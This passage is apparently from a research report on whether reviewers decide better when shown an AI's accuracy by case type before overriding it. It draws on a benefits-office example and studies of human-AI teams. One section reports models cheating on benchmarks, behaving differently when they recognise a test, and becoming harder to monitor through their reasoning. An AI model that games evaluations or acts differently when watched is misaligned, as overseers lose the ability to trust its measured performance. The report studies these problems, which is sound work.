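This sample matches the true figure exactly, but a real one would not, and its margin of error would be about 3.5 percentage points either way. Without the weights, the same 220 checks would give an estimate of 87%, and checking only the overrides would give 60%.

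With two readers per file, one case type takes 440 readings, and ten would take 4,400. The budget for checking may limit the number of case types more than anything else. American unemployment offices could use their existing quarterly audits for part of the work if the auditors did not see the AI's recommendation.

There is little direct evidence on this procedure. The closest parallel is *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), which studies how to predict neurological recovery. No one observed whether some patients would have recovered, so the researchers used experts' judgements of what would have happened, which they describe as imperfect but clinically meaningful. They separated these patients from those whose outcome was certain. A benefits office could likewise separate claims settled on appeal from claims settled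 by re-review, and investigate any large gap between the two.

### When the AI may be better than its graders

Re-review works only if the checkers can catch the AI's mistakes, and as AI systems improve, the checkers may make more mistakes than the AI does. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists, each with an answer that was easy to verify but hard to guess. They at first marked several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as wrong. When they went back to the physicists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and the model's answer was right in every one of these cases. The model's final score was 49 out of 50.

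Other physics tests have had the same problem on a larger scale. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six widely used benchmarks. On three of them, only 4 of the 152 supposed errors the physicists examined were the model's own. The other 148 came from faulty questions, reference answers or grading. For example, an automatic grader gave no credit for an answer algebraically identical to the official one. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit. The later score covers 116 questions instead of 202, so part of the rise may come from dropping questions.

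On four of the six benchmarks, though, the auditors looked only at questions where all the model's attempts had been marked wrong. This check can find correct answers that were marked wrong, but it can't find wrong answers that were marked correct. That may do little harm in physics, because two faulty calculations seldom produce the same wrong number. But when the answer is yes or no, the AI and the official answer can easily both be wrong, so the office also has to re-check claims on which everyone agreed.

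Inaccurate graders can badly distort a record. Suppose the AI is right on 95% of 1,000 claims and the graders are right on 90%, with independent errors. The graders will confirm 855 of the AI's 950 right recommendations and mistakenly approve 5 of its 50 wrong ones, so its recorded accuracy will be 86%. Of the 140 recommendations they mark as wrong, 95 will be right. If the graders tend to make the same mistakes as the AI, its recorded accuracy may instead be too high.

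The office can use the physicists' remedy and re-examine every mismatch, together with a random batch of matches. A senior panel would read both answers with their reasons, without knowing which came from the AI. Checking a cited rule against the statute is often easier than thinking of the rule unaided, so the panel may recognise a right answer that the first checkers missed. Fluent but wrong reasoning could still persuade the panel.

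### Attaching uncertainty to the count

Once an office has checked enough claims, it can decide which figures are precise enough to show. Estimating an accuracy near 90% to within ten points takes about 35 randomly chosen claims, to within five points about 140, and to within three points about 385. Disagreement accuracy takes more claims to estimate because it is closer to 50% and only some claims produce a disagreement. If it is 69%, estimating it to within five points takes about 330 disagreements, which in the example would come from nearly 1,300 claims.

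A minimum number of checked claims per case type protects reviewers against reading too much into luck. An AI might be right 90% of the time on each of 40 case types, with 50 checked claims in each. By chance alone, about one of the 40 will show an accuracy of 80% or lower and about one will show 98% or higher, so reviewers would see a weakness and a strength that don't exist.

These margins assume that each claim is a separate test of the AI, which isn't always so. Chandra and colleagues included a set of linked problems, and one agent's early sign error spread through the set. Similarly, if 50 claims from one factory closure all depend on the same disputed letter, one mistake about the letter could affect them all. The office would then have far less evidence than 50 separate claims would provide. Small groups of cases also provide little evidence. In the same study, GPT-6 Astra solved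 both problems in particle physics, but the 95% interval for its success rate is 34% to 100%.

Instead of hiding every case type with a small count, an office can move its figure towards the overall rate, by an amount that depends on how few claims it has checked. Statisticians call this shrinkage. A simple version adds *m* imaginary claims, on which the AI performs at its overall rate, to the real ones:

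adjusted accuracy = (number right + *m* × overall rate) / (number checked + *m*)

With an overall rate of 90% and *m* set at 50, the results are:

| Right / checked | Raw accuracy | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 / 10 | 60% | 85% |
| 46 / 50 | 92% | 91% |
| 36 / 50 | 72% | 81% |
| 360 / 500 | 72% | 74% |

Six out of ten could easily be bad luck, so its figure changes a lot. The figure for 360 out of 500 hardly changes, because the real claims far outnumber the imaginary ones.

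The right value of *m* depends on how much the AI's true accuracy varies between case types. If *p* is the overall rate and *s* the standard deviation of the true accuracies, *m* is roughly *p*(1 − *p*)/*s*² − 1. An *s* of about four percentage points gives an *m* of roughly 50, and an *s* of ten points gives 8. In the benefits office, the AI is right on 96% of layoffs and 72% of contested resignations. An *m* of 50 would raise the figure for contested resignations from 72% (36 out of 50) to 81%, hiding much of a real weakness. An *m* of 8 would raise it only to 74%.

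Shrinkage can therefore bring back the problem that case types were meant to solve. It does less damage if the office shrinks a case type's accuracy figure towards that of a closely related group, for example from resignations over ill health towards all contested resignations, and keeps the raw counts visible to managers.

### Keeping the record current

An AI's overall accuracy changes when the mix of claims does. If layoffs grew from three-quarters of claims to nine-tenths, overall accuracy would rise from 90% to 93.6% without any improvement in the system. Keeping a separate count for each case type solves this problem, but it doesn't account for changes within a type, such as a new law on what counts as a good reason to resign. After such a law, the old count for contested resignations no longer applies, while the count for layoffs may still be valid.

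Using only recent claims helps, but it makes the accuracy figure less precise. An office that checks 140 claims of one type each year has a margin of error of about five points. If it counts only the latest quarter, it has 35 claims and a margin of about ten points. It might show reviewers the yearly figure and use the quarterly one as an internal warning.

A new version of the model should start a new record. On the quantum field theory questions described above, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 98.7%, up from 85.3% for Opus 4.6, so the older model's record would lead people to override the newer one too often. Behaviour can change abruptly even between minor releases. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes tentative tests in which telling the model it was in a benchmark cut cheating from 34% of attempts to 7% in Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53%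 in Fable 5.1.

"Version" should cover the model and the instructions and tools around it. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of Chandra and colleagues' physics problems with web search and 46 without it, but each agent had only one full run per setting, and the researchers warn that another run could score differently. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* likewise finds that agents able to solve a task often fail to do so consistently. The office should therefore save the recommendation that the reviewer saw, since running the claim again may produce a different one.

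Reviewers can see a track record for a new version of the AI system as soon as it is released. The blind checkers never saw the AI's answers, so their own answers don't depend on which version the office was using. Before release, staff can run the new version on the same files and score it against the checkers' answers. They should keep those files away from whoever tunes the system, or the score will be too high.

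### Whether test results carry over to live use

A new version's score on old files is still a test result, and it may not match performance in use. The clearest recent evidence concerns the safety of AI agents, not the accuracy of their recommendations. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, and the real cases came from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

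The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain part of the gap. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Saying only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming a correct or an incorrect purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The test cases matched real ones only approximately, and six models are a small sample.

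OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* points out that models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use. Such a test can help an office choose between two versions, but it is much less useful for a display, which has to show reviewers the actual rate. If the test were off by 10 to 37 points, the displayed rate would be badly wrong.

Test scores can also be too high, since models sometimes cheat. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a model that kept trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. Investigators often look for cheating by reading the model's written reasoning and its actions, but this may be getting harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026)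 add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected. They are concerned with agents that carry out long tasks on their own, which are quite different from a system that recommends yes or no on a claim.

A simple statistical model like the one in Colorado cannot recognise a test, though its accuracy may still drop when new cases differ from old ones. A language model that reads whole files might recognise a test from old dates or artificial-looking documents. An office can avoid most of these cues by running the new version in the background on live claims, without showing its recommendations to reviewers, and sending a random sample of those claims for blind re-review. After checking 140 claims of each case type, the office would have an accuracy figure from real work, with a margin of about five percentage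 points, before any reviewer saw the new version's recommendations.

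## What happened when people were shown accuracy by case type

We found no experiment that directly tests whether reviewers decide better when they see an AI's record on the case type before overriding it. Such an experiment would give reviewers real cases, show half of them the record whenever they moved to override, and score both groups' decisions against the ground truth. The closest studies displayed accuracy information for some kinds of case next to the AI's answer, mostly to online workers with little at stake.

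### Flagging an AI's weak spots

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, came closest to testing this. They recruited 225 online workers in the United States and divided them among three tasks: telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, sorting satellite images into ten classes, and identifying ten species of bird. Within each task, a third of the participants worked alone. Another third were told that an AI was 90% accurate and saw its answer for each item. The last third were given the same information and also saw a message whenever an item belonged to one of two types on which the AI was weak. A typical message was "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

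The AI's answers were mock-ups, so the researchers could fix how many were right among the 30 items each person judged:

| Items | Number | AI right | Message for the last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main group | 20 | 19 (95%) | No |
| First weak group | 5 | 2 (40%) | Yes |
| Second weak group | 5 | 1 (20%) | Yes |
| All | 30 | 22 (73%) | |

The AI was weak on hotel reviews with fewer than 50 words and on those with more than three exclamation marks. Among satellite images, it was weak on clouds and glaciers, then meadows and golf courses. Among birds, it was weak on two species of wren and two species of woodpecker.

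People who saw the messages did better than people working alone in two of the three tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the gain was 6 to 22 percentage points on hotel reviews and 0 to 16 on birds. On satellite images, the three groups did not differ significantly. People working alone already got about 90% of those right, so an AI that was right on 73% could do little to improve their accuracy.

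For an office that already uses an AI, the relevant comparison is between people who saw the AI with the messages and people who saw it without them. The overall difference between these groups was not significant in any task, but each group had only about 25 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. On hotel reviews, even the people with messages scored below the AI's own 73%, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. The bird task was the only one in which people with the messages beat both the AI and people working alone.

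### Where the gains came from

The woodpecker results are the best evidence that such messages can help people correct an AI's errors. People working alone could tell the two species apart fairly well. Those who saw the AI's answers without messages did significantly worse, apparently because they accepted its mistakes. People who also saw the messages were significantly more accurate than those who saw only the answers. The messages made no significant difference in the other five weak groups.

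The woodpecker result also depends on Cabrera and colleagues' choice to define the group by the bird's true species, which nobody would know in advance in real use. Participants in the image tasks read messages saying that the model confuses two particular classes, so those who doubted the AI also had a good idea of the right answer. A benefits office could group claims only by the AI's recommendation, so each group would also include claims the AI had wrongly put there.

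The rest of the improvement came mainly from items without a message. In all three tasks, people with the AI did better on the main group than people working alone, whether or not they received messages about the weak groups. The researchers think the messages also encouraged people to rely on the AI elsewhere, because knowing where a system is weak makes it seem more dependable on other items. That is plausible, but they report no significant difference on those items between people with and without messages. On hotel reviews, the interval for the gain over working alone was 3 to 24 points without messages and 10 to 31 points with them. The intervals overlap heavily, and their midpoints are about seven points apart.

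If the effect is real, a missing figure could influence reviewers too. Suppose the benefits office shows the AI's record only for case types with enough checked claims. A reviewer who is used to seeing warnings may take a blank space as a sign that the AI is reliable on that case type, when too few claims have been checked to tell. The screen should probably say "not enough checked claims" instead of showing nothing.

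Participants who saw the messages also became more accurate as they went along, by about 0.6 points per item on hotel reviews (roughly 18 points from the first item to the last) and by half as much on birds. The researchers had not predicted this improvement, so it needs further testing, but it suggests that a 15-minute session may not reliably show how people use such information after months of work. The messages did not significantly change how much people said they trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they would use it again.

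This experiment differs from an override display in several ways. Participants saw the messages together with the AI's answer, before they had committed to an answer of their own. They were not experts, and their mistakes hurt nobody. The messages also covered only types on which the AI was usually wrong. An office would seldom deploy a system that was right on 20% of any common case type. Its reviewers would more often see a figure like the 72% for contested resignations in the earlier example, where the AI is weaker than usual but still right most of the time.

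### Why a warning is not an answer

Someone who learns that the AI is probably wrong still has to find a better answer. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy on a case type, and *s* the chance that the person finds the right answer when the AI is wrong. Accepting every recommendation of that type gives an accuracy of *p*, and rejecting every one gives (1 − *p*) × *s*. Rejecting them all is therefore better only if

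*s* > *p* / (1 − *p*)

A person who rejects every recommendation from an AI that is 20% accurate must find the right answer to at least a quarter of the items it gets wrong to do as well as they would by accepting everything. If the AI is 40% accurate, they need to find the right answer to at least two-thirds. Once the AI is right more than half the time, rejecting everything is worse than accepting everything, however skilled the person is, so they can gain only by choosing which recommendations to reject.

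With many possible answers, *s* can be very low. If a person who knows nothing about birds rejects one of ten species and guesses among the other nine, they will be right 11% of the time when the AI is wrong. That is below the 25% needed, so they should accept the AI's answer even though it is wrong four times out of five. A warning that names the likely alternative raises *s*, which may be why the woodpecker message worked.

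The hotel review results are harder to explain, because there were only two possible answers. If the AI wrongly said "genuine", the review was fake. Participants could have scored 26 out of 30 (87%) by reversing the AI's answer on all ten flagged reviews, seven of which it got wrong, and accepting its answer on the rest, but they did nothing like that. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that the messages did not make clear what to do. People may also be unwilling to call a review fake without a reason of their own, even when it probably is.

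Benefits claims also have two possible answers, but an official who reverses a refusal must usually justify paying. The official has to find that justification in the file or the law, because an accuracy figure can't provide it. If they find none, knowing that the AI has a poor record makes them uneasy about the refusal but doesn't help them reach a decision they can defend.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. The model was right on 46 of the 122 questions and wrong on 76. Seeing both answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on the questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant. Seeing both answers seems to have helped people recognise a correct suggestion more than it helped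 them reject an incorrect one.

### Advice on each case, or training beforehand

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) tried a related idea with real AI models in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. In one task, participants looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of language models, with GPT-3.5 assisting them.

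An algorithm searched earlier participants' decisions for groups of similar cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model described each group. When a new case fell into one of these groups, some participants saw the description with advice to use or ignore the AI. Others took a short course before they started, and some had both the course and the advice. In the course, participants tried an example from each group, learned whether they and the AI had been right, and then saw how accurate people and the AI were across the group.

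| | Road images | Quiz questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI and advice on each case | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI and the course | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI, the course and the advice | 79.9% | 73.7% |

Only the course on road images led to a significant improvement over people with AI. Advice on each case did not significantly help there, and on the quiz it was followed by a drop of about five points, not quite significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The advice also added about six seconds to each question. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that it was not effective in the form they used.

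The paper offers two reasons why the course did not improve quiz scores. The AI, GPT-3.5, scored about 20 points higher than people working alone, so they had less to gain from knowing when to ignore it. It also gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer and sometimes wrote that the question could not be answered, which already warned people to be careful.

The advice differs from a track record because it told people what to do, not how often the AI had been right. A card listing the AI's accuracy by category was closer to a track record, but every participant saw it before starting. With no comparison group, there is no way to tell what effect the card had.

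The card also had some poorly chosen case types. It gave the AI's accuracy as 90% for images with more than five traffic lights, 62% for images with one to four, and 86% for images with none. Participants had to say whether an image contained a traffic light, so they couldn't know which of these figures applied without first answering that question. They could recognise other categories on the card, such as images without cars, before knowing the answer.

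### Learning where the AI fails

Quiz scores may have been the wrong way to judge the course. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) point out that someone may correctly judge that the AI will fail on a question but still be unable to answer it, so their score doesn't change. They repeated the quiz study with the same descriptions of GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses, but asked participants only whether they would use the AI for each question.

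Eighteen of the 20 participants became better at anticipating the AI's failures after the teaching, and the average improvement was large. However, the participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. They also answered the same questions before and after the teaching, with no untaught group for comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice.

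The effect of the teaching varied widely by subject. Participants' accuracy at anticipating failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on questions about moral scenarios, apparently because people applied descriptions that did not fit. An override display would avoid this problem if software assigned the case type, because reviewers would not have to work out which record applies.

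Stringham and colleagues also ask how many of a model's errors fall into groups that would be useful to warn people about. A group's coverage is the share of all the model's errors that it contains, and its error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. They set the threshold at an error ratio of at least 0.5, which means the model is wrong on at least a third of the cases in the group.

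They applied this to 4,900 school mathematics problems sorted by the skill each one needs. GPT-3.5 had five skills above the bar, which contained 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, with 11.2% of its errors. Both models are old, and the groups came from a school curriculum, so a different way of sorting the problems might have captured more of the errors. Still, the comparison suggests that any record by case type will give reviewers little help in deciding when to override if the AI's remaining mistakes are spread thinly across all types, because the figures will all look much the same.

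The errors are far more concentrated in the benefits example. The AI makes 30 errors on 750 layoffs (96% accuracy) and 70 on 250 contested resignations (72% accuracy). Contested resignations therefore have a coverage of 70% and an error ratio of 0.39 (70 errors to 180 correct answers). That ratio is below the threshold of 0.5, but leaving these cases out of an office's display would be a mistake. Stringham and colleagues recommend that the people affected help choose the threshold, and note that a lower one may suit medical diagnosis and other work where errors have serious consequences.

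### Pilots and target detection

Aviation and defence researchers studied these questions well before current AI. Their experiments are useful because some involved professionals, but most showed people the machine's confidence in the case at hand rather than its accuracy on past cases.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving flight simulator. A neural network helped them detect and handle ice forming on the aircraft, and they had to decide whether to follow it. Half the pilots knew only the system's overall reliability. The other half saw a continually updated indication of how confident it was.

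The pilots who saw updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They also estimated the system's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working. These results, from experienced professionals in a realistic setting, support the idea that specific information is more useful than an overall figure. But the pilots saw the system's live confidence, not its past accuracy. They could also see whether their response was working, whereas a benefits official who overrides a refusal may never learn whether that was right.

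Defence researchers studied a similar problem in combat identification, where a device on a soldier's rifle queries a transponder on another soldier's helmet to help tell friend from enemy. They examined whether telling people how reliable the device was would change how much they relied on it. They tried response bias, a person's general readiness to give one answer over the other, as a possible measure of reliance. Response bias is separate from the ability to tell friend from enemy, so an accuracy figure can change it without improving that ability.

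Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, asked 41 students to detect targets in simulated radar images, each shown for one second. An aid then reported its confidence that a target was present as 75%, 50% or 25%, except on some trials where it gave no advice. The students were told that this figure measured how well the image matched a template, but it also equaled the percentage of images with that rating that contained a target.

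The students followed the figures closely. With clear images, they reported a target on 77% of trials when the aid was 75% confident, on 52% when it was 50% confident and on 34% when it was 25% confident. When the aid was 75% confident, they also raised more false alarms, reporting a target in 63% of the images that had none, compared with 36% when they had no advice.

Some increase in false alarms is reasonable, because a target is more likely when the aid is confident. But the averages imply that students were right on about 70% of the trials at 75% confidence, when they would have been right on 75% by saying "target" every time. Their brief look at the image helped a little. When they reported no target despite the 75% rating, they were right about 40% of the time, compared with 25% if they had picked those images at random. Because that was still less than half, departing from the aid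 lowered their scores. Reviewers who see an accuracy figure could likewise be better than chance at choosing which cases to override and still do worse than the AI alone.

A confidence display may also have no effect. Price (2012), in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, had people choose prescription drug plans using a decision aid that showed its confidence as numbers, bars, pie charts, colours or faces. None of these formats changed trust or performance compared with showing no confidence. Price argues that designers should test such displays against a group without one before introducing them. McGuirl and Sarter's comparison group knew the system's overall reliability, so their result measures the benefit of live confidence over an overall figure, not over no information.

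### Doctors who saw what their colleagues had done

A study of intensive-care doctors comes closer to an override display in its sequence of events, but not in what it showed them. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked 25 physicians to think aloud while planning treatment for four patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Each physician had AI information for only three of the patients. The software found the 100 most similar patients in a large set of hospital records, and some versions of the screen showed how often those patients had received a given treatment.

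In two of these versions, the physician selected a plan and the screen then showed how common it had been. One physician wanted to stop intravenous fluids and give diuretics, drugs that remove fluid from the body. After learning that almost nobody had done this for similar patients, the physician looked for other ways to deal with the excess fluid. The researchers saw four cases in which physicians second-guessed a treatment because it was rare. An override display is likewise meant to make reviewers reconsider a decision they have in mind when they see a figure that counts against it.

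Physicians did not always pause. Some dismissed the common choice as a sign that their colleagues act too soon. Others saw that the figures matched their own view and felt more confident. When the records showed no clear favourite, some concluded that several treatments were acceptable and went ahead with the one they preferred.

Physicians can't tell from the treatments similar patients received whether those treatments were right or how accurate an AI is. Relying on those treatments risks repeating old mistakes, as does relying on a track record that treats reviewers' past decisions as the ground truth. Sivaraman and colleagues also had no correct answers to score the physicians against, because experts often disagree about how to treat complicated sepsis. Their study can show how professionals use a figure in their reasoning, but not whether their decisions improved.

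Two of the screens gave no prediction for a plan that fewer than ten of the 100 similar patients had received. Physicians found this frustrating when they were considering an unusual plan, and one complained that the screen "just never really provided an answer". If a benefits office hides the record for rare case types, its reviewers will have no figure for unfamiliar claims, which may be the ones they most want help with.

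### The missing experiment with professionals

We found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that compared the decisions of professionals who saw an AI's accuracy by case type with those of colleagues who did not. The 227 radiologists in the chest X-ray study described earlier all learned how accurate the AI was on various conditions, so the study can't isolate the effect of that information.

*One Size Fits None* (2025) reports that the performance of medical AI models varied across groups of patients, and calls for a leaflet like the one that comes with a medicine, listing a model's performance for each group. A doctor might read such a leaflet once, when the hospital introduces the system, and have forgotten the relevant figure by the time they see a patient from a group for which the model performs poorly. Showing the figure on the screen would mean the doctor didn't have to remember it, but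 nobody seems to have tested whether this would lead to better decisions.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested a breakdown of AI advice by type of input rather than by type of case. Some participants saw only the AI's overall advice. Others also saw separate advice for each type of input, an explanation, or both. Participants accepted right advice or overrode wrong advice in 61.8% of decisions when they saw only the overall advice, and in 66.9% when they saw both additions.

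The extra detail changed how often people followed the AI, but not how well they told its right advice from its wrong advice. The AI was right 75% of the time. Across all versions of the screen, people overrode it in 30.5% of trials. The advice was wrong in about 32% of those overrides (their override precision), or 9.7% of all trials, so people caught about 39% of the AI's errors. Accepting all of the AI's advice would have scored 75%, higher than people scored with any version of the screen. An accuracy figure could therefore raise scores just by making people follow the AI more often.

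## Choosing when the figure appears

An office with a reliable accuracy figure still has to decide when reviewers see it. The figure could appear before the reviewer judges the claim, beside every recommendation, only when the reviewer tries to override, or only when the reviewer seems to be relying on the AI too much or too little. The timing determines how often the figure appears, which of the AI's mistakes it could help correct, and even which figure makes sense. In the earlier example, where reviewers override 150 of 1,000 claims and accept 40 wrong recommendations, the options compare like this:

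| When the figure appears | Figure that fits | Times shown | Accepted errors it could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reviewer judges | Accuracy on the case type | 1,000 | 40 |
| Beside every recommendation | Accuracy on the case type, for that answer | 1,000 | 40 |
| On an attempted override | Disagreement accuracy | 150 | 0 |
| When reliance looks mistaken | Depends on the rule | Depends on the rule | Depends on the rule |

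Disagreement accuracy applies only once the reviewer and the AI disagree, so it makes sense to show it when the reviewer attempts an override. If the figure appears before the reviewer has made a judgement, the office can't use separate figures for approvals and refusals, because showing the refusal figure would reveal that the AI had recommended refusal.

### A warning when forecasters tried to change a forecast

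The closest test of prompting people when they try to override a system comes from sales forecasting. In *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems*, Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues (2011) asked 130 business students in Sydney to act as forecasters for a manufacturer that supplies supermarkets. Each student made 41 monthly forecasts of demand for a product, and could keep or change a starting forecast from a statistical program.

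The program extrapolated past sales and didn't account for upcoming promotions, so changing its forecast made sense in the nine months with a supermarket promotion. In the 25 ordinary months, there was usually no good reason to change it. In the other seven months, the screen showed rumours and managers' hunches, which were a poor guide to demand.

About a third of the students received advice. If they tried to change the forecast in a month without a promotion, they saw a message that "any change you make to the forecast is likely to reduce accuracy". To go ahead, they had to press a button labelled "Yes, I still want to change the forecast". If they left the forecast alone in a promotion month, they saw advice to consider changing it. Another third received no advice, and the software blocked the rest from making small changes.

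| | Ordinary months | Rumour months |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts students tried to change, no advice | 21% | 51% |
| Forecasts students tried to change, with advice | 21% | 51% |
| Attempts that went ahead despite the warning | 77% | 78% |
| Changes that improved accuracy, no advice | 21% | 30% |
| Changes that improved accuracy, after the warning | 18% | 28% |

The warning was usually right, but it stopped just under a quarter of the changes students attempted. In ordinary months, 82% of the changes they went ahead with failed to improve accuracy. The changes they kept were no better than those made by students who never saw a warning, so they apparently did not use the pause to drop their weakest ideas. In a benefits office, that would mean fewer overrides with no gain in override precision.

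Overall accuracy did not improve significantly either. The average error, measured against the underlying pattern of demand, was 23.4% both with and without advice. Students would have done slightly better by leaving the program's forecasts unchanged, for an average error of 22.4%. They improved on those forecasts in promotion months, but their changes in other months added more error than they had removed.

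Blocking small changes increased students' errors. Students often got round the block by entering a larger change, and their average error was 27.1%. A reviewer making a yes-or-no decision can't enter a larger override, but might respond to a barrier by writing a stronger justification than the file supports.

The warning differed from a track record because it gave no percentage. "Likely to reduce accuracy" could mean that a change reduces accuracy 55% of the time or 95%, and the students had no record of what happened when earlier forecasters ignored the advice. Goodwin and colleagues suggest adding that feedback, which would come close to a track record, but they did not test it. Their participants were also students with no financial stake in their accuracy.

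### Why the warning failed

Goodwin and colleagues offer three possible explanations. People may discount advice they didn't ask for, they may resent a challenge to a decision they have just made, or a terse message may not outweigh the reasons they already have.

The experiment's results cast doubt on whether the first two explanations are complete. The advice to change a forecast in promotion months was also unsolicited and also challenged a decision the student had just made. Yet students followed it 48% of the time, about twice as often as they followed the warning not to change one.

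As evidence for the third explanation, the researchers point out that students ignored the advice most often in rumour months, when they had a vivid story to weigh against it. But the rate was only slightly higher, at 78% compared with 77% in ordinary months. Rumours made students much more likely to attempt a change but barely affected what they did after seeing the warning.

People who try to override the AI may be the most confident in their own judgment. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* includes an analysis of 206 trials in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42%, after adjusting for whether the person and the AI were right. If reviewers behave the same way, a figure shown when someone tries to override the AI will mostly reach people who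 are hard to persuade.

People can ignore an accuracy figure, though a percentage might be harder to dismiss than the word "likely". In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants knew that the AI was 85% accurate. They answered a question and could revise their answer only if the AI disagreed. The experiment tested whether people would reject the AI's advice out of concern about how they looked to others. People given that concern followed the AI 4.5 percentage points less often, and their accuracy fell by 2.7 points to 78.2%.

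That is 60 fewer right answers for every 100 extra rejections, so people's replacement answers were right only about 25% of the time, assuming the AI was right in 85% of those cases. The AI was probably right less often than that when people disagreed with it, so the true accuracy of the replacements may be lower. A reviewer whose colleagues can see every withdrawn override may have a similar reason not to withdraw one.

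Asking for a reason may work better than giving a warning. Goodwin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Goodwin in which forecasters who had to give reasons for their changes made fewer unnecessary changes and were just as willing to make useful ones. Even asking "Do you wish to make an adjustment?" reduced the unnecessary changes. An override screen could show the AI's record and, as suggested earlier, ask reviewers to name any source outside the file.

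### How planners' changes turn out at work

Working forecasters don't do much better than the students. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies to measure how much people's changes improved the software's forecasts. The changes typically made forecasts more accurate and less biased for only just over half of the products, though results varied between datasets.

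Upward changes were more likely to make a forecast worse, while downward ones usually improved it, especially when they were large. Forecasters seemed to respond to irrelevant or not very informative cues, and the researchers found only weak evidence that they made good use of relevant information the software lacked.

This analysis didn't test prompts, but the pattern suggests when to show one. Downward changes usually help, and a warning on every change would interrupt them, so a company would do better to warn only on upward changes. Similarly, a benefits office might find that it needs a prompt when reviewers override a payment but not a refusal.

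Showing the figure only when reviewers attempt an override also does little to reduce how often it appears if they override constantly. Goodwin and colleagues cite a large food company that changed 91% of its software's forecasts. There, a figure shown at every attempted change would have appeared almost as often as one shown beside every forecast.

### Judging before or after seeing the recommendation

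The timing of the recommendation also matters. Nevada's referees see it first, so they attempt overrides only when they still disagree after seeing it. Berger and colleagues argue that giving people AI advice before they decide preserves their final say but can make them worse at using it, because they then have to tell good advice from bad.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested both orders in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024). In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three crimes and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. Half gave their judgement before seeing the AI's assessment, and half saw the assessment first. In one case, the AI's assessment contradicted the witnesses.

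On that case, 66% of the people who judged first answered correctly before seeing the AI's assessment. Only 37% of those who had already seen the wrong assessment gave the right answer when asked for their own judgement. But the advantage largely disappeared once the first group saw the assessment too. When asked to confirm or modify it, 43% of the first group gave the right answer, compared with 34% of the other group, and the difference was not significant.

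Only 25 of the 150 people ended up with the AI's wrong answer, and the totals imply that 67 chose "medium". Many people seem to have compromised between the evidence and the AI's answer, which an official deciding a yes-or-no claim can't do. A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases had much the same result. Those who judged first made better judgements on their own, but their decisions were no better once they saw the wrong assessment.

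Participants in these experiments did not know how often the AI was right, so a track record might have helped them keep a correct first judgement. Agudo and colleagues also describe a study by Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues in which participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a program's prediction and its accuracy rate of 68%. Only a minority changed their minds. This suggests people can keep to their own judgement when they know an AI is often wrong, though making their prediction before seeing the program's may also have contributed.

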